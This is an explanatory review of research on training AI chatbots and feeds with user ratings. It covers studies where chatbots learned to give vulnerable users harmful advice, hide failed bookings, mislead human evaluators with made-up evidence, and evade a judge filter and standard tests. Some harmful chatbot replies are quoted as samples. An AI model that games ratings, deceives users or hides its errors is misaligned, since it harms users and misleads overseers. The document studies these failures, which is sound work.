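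In a third setting, users asked the chatbot whether to do something risky. They then made a choice, told the chatbot how it went and rated its next reply. The simulation made harmful choices feel good, so encouraging those choices raised the ratings. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the trained chatbot advised the patient to "trust your gut".

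In the last setting, politics, the chatbot agreed with users fairly often even before training. After training, it agreed with extreme views too. It told a user who asked about political violence that violence was "absolutely necessary" and praised Stalin's results.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, then became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, a judge model eventually rated all conversations with vulnerable users as harmful. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results more slowly.

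### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than get approval for a relapse. The researchers therefore added users who gave higher ratings to good advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user, like those a commercial chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

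Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest ordinary advice. In one comparison, a man called Mateo wrote that he had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When notes about him described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

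The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when its notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only other difference between the groups was whether they liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the people who liked red. In another version, the notes and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to rely on what users wrote next. It made more mistakes in this version, where 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

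In a blog post about the work, the researchers suggest that the number of vulnerable users in the training data matters more than their share. If so, a company with 10 million rated conversations might have enough examples even if only 0.1% of them, or 10,000, came from vulnerable users.

### Standard tests that missed the change

The researchers ran the trained chatbots through three existing tests. One measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much the user's opinion of a poem, argument or proof affects the chatbot's feedback on it. The last measures how often a chatbot uses toxic language at least once in 25 attempts to complete a sentence. The 2025 version of the paper gives these scores, where lower is better:

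| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky choices | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking chatbot had learned to hide failed bookings, yet its test scores were the same as before training. The chatbot that targeted 2% of therapy users scored slightly better than the original. Neither result is very surprising, because the tests include no failed bookings and no notes about gullible users. In a comment under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse if the test prompts included such notes. Reading conversations like those used in training is a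 more direct check, but usually only the developer has them.

### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from two existing safety datasets. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the test scores, as the table shows, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

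The other remedy was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere or solved the problem.

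Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations failed on therapy and politics. The judge caught most of them, but among the conversations it let through, slightly more indulgent replies still got better ratings. The chatbot learned to be more and more indulgent, until the judge was rejecting almost all of the therapy conversations. A filter that removes every clearly harmful example can therefore still leave ratings that train a chatbot toward harmful behavior.

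The judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but missed subtler evasions. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When trained without the judge's filter, the chatbot invented dates and a price of $50. When trained with it, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The judge's instructions said that hiding an error from the user counted as deception, but it didn't classify this reply as deceptive. The ratings still rewarded any reply that avoided mentioning the error, so the chatbot learned a different way to avoid mentioning it.

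Asking the chatbot to reason before answering didn't help much either. In one deliberately extreme test, its notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. In its reasoning, the chatbot usually presented the drug as good for the user, although the researchers had never trained it on that reasoning. A developer who reads such reasoning to check a model's motives could easily be wrongly reassured.

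### Real evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training can also teach models to mislead real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote code to solve a problem.

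The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward based on ratings of similar answers and the other with a reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train the programming model, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

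They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
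|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the models gave hardly any more correct ones. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after training, which means the change wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

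After training, the reading model was better at producing arguments for wrong answers. Its output included made-up evidence both before and after training, but afterward the evidence was more convincing and the arguments had fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% and its mistake was easier to find.

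The researchers also trained models using whether the output was actually correct as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from faults in the ratings rather than from training itself.

Experts with more time might have been misled less often, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether asking raters for more than a simple verdict would help. But the experiment shows why checking raters only once, before training, may not be enough. Suppose an insurer finds that its auditors catch 59% of wrong decisions, then trains its software to win their approval. If the software changes as the reading model did in the first row, the auditors will catch only 35%, and the insurer won't know unless it tests them again on the new decisions.

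### Ratings given after the consequences

In a study by Liang and colleagues, shoppers changed their minds about one of two chatbots after learning what they had bought. The researchers had trained the chatbots on different ratings, one set given straight after the conversation and the other after a simulated purchase. For training, a larger language model played the shoppers, decided what they bought and simulated the result. It also compared 10,000 pairs of conversations, and the chatbots learned from its preferences.

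The chatbot knew each product's features and the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- A shopper who buys nothing scores 0.
- A shopper who buys something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

For example, someone who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

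With immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose throughout training, but their average score fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, although none did. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and scores both rose, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement. The researchers found the same contrast for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

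The experiment with real people used only the shopping task. Participants who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average score of −0.16, compared with 0.43 for those who used the other chatbot. Their regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%, compared with 23% for the other group.

Delaying the rating helps only if the harm appears before the user gives it. The simulated patient who skipped a transplant drug also rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, but reported feeling "free and liberated", so the later rating rewarded the bad advice. Waiting until the traveller reached the front desk would be enough for a hotel booking, but the harm from a refused scan might take years to appear.

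Some consequences never become visible to the person giving the rating. In the experiment with real people, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. They couldn't mark a chatbot down for talking them out of a good purchase, because they never found out that the purchase was good. An insurer that asked patients to rate its refusals later would have the same problem, known as selective labels.

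Another proposed remedy changes the training instead of the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a rule that training must not make the model agree with users' opinions more often, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. The rule targets only agreement, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a chatbot from hiding a failed booking.

### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

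Later work challenges the idea that a chatbot will harm only vulnerable users. In the 2024 experiments, the chatbot had notes or other clues about who those users were. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it can't tell. The researchers used a method that trains empathetic chatbots with a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In the method's standard set, 24.6% of simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each mix.

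The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. The untrained model told 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed that they weren't in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3.1 or 4.4 points, depending on which model judged the replies.

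The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory to find out whether the model had become worse at telling who was at fault or just more lenient:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

strictness = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of blameless posters that the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The untrained model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, so its discrimination was about 0.69 and its strictness about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered strictness by 0.46 and raised discrimination slightly, by 0.12. Together, these changes imply that the model would clear about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

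The model could still tell the two groups apart, but it had become more lenient with both. An insurer would get a similar result by keeping its software's scores and lowering the threshold for approval. The share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 11 points even among those who had asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who had not.

When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the 2024 chatbot. It told at least 96% of posters who wanted validation that they weren't at fault, whether or not this was true, and became stricter with those who didn't. It's less clear whether a meaningless clue is enough to produce this targeting. Targeting appeared in the experiment with red and blue but not in a single run with an arbitrary label for each type of user, though that run was unusual in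 other ways.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional reaction with another model's rating of the whole conversation, but this helped only a little. The rating model wasn't told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between the 50% mix and the mix without validation-seekers shrank from 17 points to 13. The conversation still showed how pleased the user seemed, which probably influenced the ratings.

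Excluding validation-seeking users from the training worked, but a company would have to know who they are. Predictions based on the opening message were right about what a user wanted only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Standard sycophancy tests again missed most of the change.

The researchers also tested empathetic chatbots that others had released. Five of the six usable chatbots cleared more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than the models they were built from did. These chatbots differ from the original models in many ways, so the user mix may not be the cause. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

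### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with real users, such as training a chatbot on the reactions of people tempted by heroin. They also let researchers change one variable at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with the mix of users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work with promising results from training with simulated users.

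The researchers decide what simulated users like. Williams and colleagues wrote in their instructions that one kind of vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, and their instructions for booking customers included "The user doesn't like errors." They also told the booking chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot learns from such ratings, but not how often real people give them.

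Williams and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and risky choices don't reliably lead to better ratings. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they argue that a small minority of users with these preferences would be enough to produce it.

The experiment with 2% of users supports this reply for therapy, provided the chatbot can identify the minority. If it can't, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller effect. At 3.1 points for every 10% of users, a minority of 2% would raise the share of at-fault posters who are cleared by only about 0.6 points, assuming the relationship holds for such small groups. A company that gives its chatbot a detailed memory of each user may therefore be taking a bigger risk than one that doesn't.

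There is some evidence that real people's ratings have similar faults. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found human preference datasets reward flattering and validating replies. Wen and colleagues' work with human evaluators shows that training can exploit what real people fail to notice. This makes the booking result more believable, but it is weaker evidence for the therapy result, which depends on people wanting harmful advice.

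Experiments with real participants can help close this gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and choices change. A developer could run the same test before and after training a model on ratings to see whether tactics that work on simulated users also work on people.

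## Studies of how people rate decisions and advice

The simple rating model used earlier has one weight for whether a decision was correct and another for whether it favoured the person rating it. Experiments with people can estimate both weights, but most have measured only the effect of a favourable outcome. Some older studies of teachers and doctors come closer to testing whether better work gets higher ratings, because researchers could follow the results of that work for years.

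### Passing or failing at random

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers told 579 workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read a description of the algorithm, submitted a worker ID for it to check and received a pass or fail that was in fact assigned at random.

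The workers then answered six questions about the algorithm's fairness on a 7-point scale. Those who failed rated it 1.04 points lower than those who passed. The researchers had also shown some workers evidence of bias, including error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, while the others saw nearly equal rates. Seeing the bias lowered the rating by only 0.41 points.

Part of the reaction to failing may have been reasonable. Of the 579 workers, 426 had expected to pass, so a fail looked like a mistake to them. But workers who had expected to fail also rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, even though they would have considered that decision wrong by their own estimate. The experiment can't show how much people care about correctness itself, because nobody assessed whether the workers deserved the qualification.

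If an insurer's claimants reacted as these workers did, removing a large bias against women and minorities would raise the insurer's average fairness rating by about 0.4 points. The insurer could get the same increase by approving another 38 of every 100 claims, valid or not.

### Fair procedures and unwelcome results

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with more than 1,500 Chicago residents. Their opinion of the police and courts depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Research on procedural justice has repeatedly found that people accept a bad result more readily if they think the process was fair, for example because someone listened to them and applied the rules consistently.

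Wang and colleagues found little sign of this. They varied what workers read about who had built the algorithm, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether the company published details of it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these features had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Reading that the company published details made workers react more strongly to evidence of bias. But the workers read only a sentence or two about each feature and had no chance to explain their record to anyone, so the experiment didn't test the kind of treatment that mattered to people in Chicago.

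Letting people give their opinion can make them think a procedure is fairer, even if it doesn't change the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students did a task with a target set by the experimenter. Those who could give their opinion before the target was set thought the procedure was fairer than those who had no say. The ratings of those who could speak only after it was set fell in between. An insurer might therefore improve its fairness ratings by adding a comment box, even if nobody reads the comments.

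Surveys can separate process from outcome to some extent by asking about each. A review cited by Wang and colleagues found that people distinguish between a favourable outcome and a fair one in their answers. Favourability explained 24% of the variation in satisfaction with a task but only 7% of the variation in commitment to an organisation, so its measured influence depends on the question asked. But separate questions aren't enough. Several of the six questions in the Mechanical Turk experiment were explicitly about the process, and participants who were randomly given a fail still gave lower ratings.

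It helps to compare people who got the same result. Suppose an insurer approves 60% of claims, and claimants rate its process 4 out of 5 after an approval and 3 after a denial. The average rating is 3.6. If the insurer starts approving 80% of claims and nothing else changes, the average rises to 3.8. If it instead keeps its decisions the same but explains them better in its denial letters, and denied claimants then rate it 3.5, the average also rises to 3.8. Only the separate averages for approved and denied claimants show which change happened. Even these can mislead if the insurer changes which claims it denies, because the people in each group then change too. Randomly choosing which claimants get the old letter and which get the new one avoids this problem.

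### Preferences for agreeable answers

People can rate advice more highly when it agrees with them, much as they can rate a decision more highly when its outcome favours them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

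No single feature of an answer made crowdworkers more than about 6 percentage points more or less likely to choose it. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthful answers also had an advantage. A model trained on these choices would therefore be rewarded both for agreeing with the user and for being truthful, and these goals conflict whenever the user is wrong.

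The researchers then tested that situation directly with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one a model of human preferences rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, and people who believed it themselves might have done worse.

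Ratings also depend on how a correction is written. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Later work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this research implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They took three sets of human choices between answers, graded how agreeable each answer was, and had a model judge whether the user's claims were valid. The advantage below is how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose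 the less agreeable one. In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

| Who chose | Advantage, all claims | Advantage, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (the dataset Sharma and colleagues used) | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Paid raters in five countries, for a project on diverse values | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

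The difference in the last column is large. Chatbot Arena visitors vote on replies to their own messages, as users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they favoured agreement most where it was least deserved. The raters in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The three groups saw different conversations and followed different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a personal stake. But it does suggest that a company could reduce the reward for flattery by changing whom it asks for ratings and how it asks them.

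### Advice about a quarrel

People in personal conflicts have a strong reason to want agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. The models did so 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had blamed the person asking, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time on average.

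The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One of these also varied the reply's warmth, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic advice changed their answers on 7-point scales, compared with the critical advice.

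| Question | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you apologise or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you use this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The imagined conflicts are the better test of whether ratings follow quality, because the ratings can be compared with the Reddit readers' verdicts. The critical replies agreed with those verdicts, but participants thought the flattering ones were better. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of participants who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read flattery.

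The results from real conflicts are harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous cases, and nobody established who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", regardless of what the user had done. Someone who had behaved well would have had good reason to give that chatbot a low rating. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It also measured what people intended to do about the conflict rather than what they did.

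Advice can influence people even when they give it a low rating. Participants rated the quality of the same reply 0.64 points lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their views of the conflict about as much either way. A company that looked only at ratings could therefore underestimate how much its chatbot affects people who say they distrust it.

Two later studies included a more ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the chatbots. On a 5-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.47 to 0.64 points lower than the others for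 satisfaction and 0.71 to 0.81 points lower for respect. The other three versions got similar ratings.

These three versions differed widely in reliability. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions. The version without special instructions ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7%, the strongly sycophantic one 8.7% and the accuracy-first one 81.9%. The most reliable version therefore had the lowest ratings, and the ratings didn't distinguish between the other three.

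But the policy questions had no right answers, so the study doesn't show that people preferred falsehoods. They may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement. Sycophancy also didn't always do measurable harm. When another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, the final emails were about equally good across versions.

In the other study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say it had given the most useful advice. Many seem to have known what they were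 choosing, and it may have been a sensible choice for someone who mainly wants company.

### Professors and later grades

Studies of chatbots last minutes or weeks, but universities have used student ratings for decades. These ratings are hard to test, mainly because students choose their teachers. If the best students choose the most popular professors, those professors will seem more effective than they are.

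In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) avoided this problem by using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, and everyone taking a course has the same syllabus and exams. It also requires later courses that build on the first ones, so even students who hated introductory calculus have to take more mathematics and several engineering courses.

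Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings. But on average, the students of better-rated professors did worse in the later courses. One calculus professor had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best results in the introductory course, but came last when the researchers ranked professors by how their students did afterwards.

A likely explanation is that some professors taught mainly what was on the exam, which they had seen in advance. Their students got good grades and were pleased, but learned less that would help them later. Less experienced professors without doctorates tended to produce this pattern. The exam results were misleading in the same way as the ratings, so an academy that replaced ratings with exam scores would have rewarded many of the same professors.

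The random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence, although the academy's students are not typical and the ratings came only from introductory calculus. The size of the problem is less certain than its existence. In the abstract of their working paper, which also covered other subjects, Carrell and West call student ratings "poor predictors" of later results, a weaker claim than the negative relationship in the published article.

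### Satisfied patients and their health

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found a similar conflict between ratings and results in medicine. The study used a national survey of 51,946 US adults and, for some of them, records of later deaths. The most satisfied quarter of patients were less likely to visit an emergency department than the least satisfied quarter, but they had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay, spent 8.8% more on health care, and had a 26% higher risk of dying during the study.

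Doctors who agree to every scan and prescription might please their patients while exposing them to unnecessary risks. But the researchers didn't assign patients to doctors at random, so the illness may have come first. Someone with a serious disease sees doctors often, may come to know and like them, and is more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and repeated the analysis without people who said they were in poor health or had three or more chronic diseases. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the results for spending and use of care barely changed. This weakens the objection, but surveys can't record everything patients know about how ill they are.

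The 26% difference in deaths is large enough to be a reason for doubt. The forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a criticism, apparently from the physician Brenda Sirovich's response to the study, that this difference is far larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes such as hospital stays. If extra treatment were killing satisfied patients, one might expect a large difference in treatment and a smaller one in deaths.

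Other research has found that good ratings and good care go together. A 2013 review of 55 studies by Cathal Doyle, Laura Lennox and Derek Bell found that patients generally reported better experiences where care was safer and more effective. Most of this evidence is also correlational, and a well-run hospital may produce both good care and pleased patients without either causing the other. But surveys of patients' experience often ask about specific events, such as whether a nurse explained a new medicine. A patient can answer that accurately without knowing whether the medicine was the right one, and the explanation makes the patient more likely to take the medicine properly.

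### When ratings follow quality

People rate sycophantic chatbots less favourably when they can see the mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version that agreed with whatever they guessed. After the first question, they could stop using the chatbot. In the ordinary group, 47 of 50 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

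Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, reported trust fell significantly only in the half who learned the answers. This fits the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which ratings changed after people found out what they had bought. But of the 16 participants in Carro's study who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout and never saw the answers, 15 still said it was neither reliable nor accurate. Their behaviour would have been a worse guide to the chatbot's quality than their comments.

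The flattery from Carro's chatbot was unusually blatant, and the study excluded 70 people, some for not following instructions and others because the chatbot hadn't flattered them. Subtler flattery is harder to detect. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that users trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them in a neutral tone, but less when it also complimented them, because it seemed less authentic. Training a chatbot on user ratings could therefore teach it to stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them.

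Beginners have particular trouble noticing sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a chatbot to help find faults in machine-learning programs. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did poorly, yet most participants noticed no sycophancy. An expert would have been more likely to notice the chatbot repeating a misconception, but experts need its help less. Many patients who ask a chatbot about a diagnosis, like these novices, lack the expertise to notice such errors.

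Ratings also depend on what people are asked to rate. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. A company that asked only whether people enjoyed the conversation would choose the validating chatbot, even though asking what they had learned might favor the challenging one. People who feel they have learned something may not have, as the air force students' later grades suggest.

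For an insurer, this means asking claimants about things they can know, such as whether the denial letter gave a reason, whether anyone asked for the physiotherapist's notes, and how long they waited on the phone. The insurer can check some of these answers against its own files.

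## Recommender systems that rank by user reactions and surveys

Video and social media companies have been building user feedback into their objectives for well over a decade, so their feeds offer the longest record of how this works in practice. A recommender system decides which posts or videos each user sees, and in what order. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

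score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's version, which includes likes, follows and the answers a user would probably give to a survey. A model learns the chance of each response from past behaviour, but people choose the weights, much as an insurer chooses its error costs.

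Suppose a feed has to order two posts, with these invented chances of each reaction:

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| An attack on a politician | 5% | 10% | 1% |

If a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 30, the photo scores 0.60 and the attack 0.85, so the attack ranks first. If the company cuts the emoji reaction to 1.5 points, the photo scores 0.53 and the attack 0.50, and the order reverses. Comments count for even more, since raising the chance of a comment by half a percentage point adds as much to a post's score as raising the chance of a like by 15 percentage points.

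### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has used the weights in this example. In January 2018 its head of News Feed announced that the company would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family (Mosseri 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

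*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, used internal documents to report a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and the company feared people might eventually leave. Facebook measured the change's success with a point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

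By its own measures, Facebook got much of what it wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

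Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had started writing for the new formula, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

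These accounts came from people with something to gain from a different formula. BuzzFeed, for example, had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Politics in Poland and Spain might also have become nastier without Facebook. Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Part of the formula favoured posts that people were likely to keep sharing or commenting on as they passed from user to user. In early tests, less false content spread when Facebook reduced the effect of this part on posts about health and civic matters. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it to other posts if that meant a material loss of the interactions the formula was meant to increase.

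Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to people who blame the formula for political division in general, but the researchers made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded angry posts. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting leaked material selectively and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good.

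### The weight of an angry face

Facebook's emoji reactions included "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", and at first they all had the same weight. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced the later changes for the Washington Post:

| Date | Angry, in likes | Love and sad, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

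In 2017, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it probably means the post made a stronger impression. But that impression could be bad. Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face for posts they disliked, although the ranking formula would then show them more posts like those.

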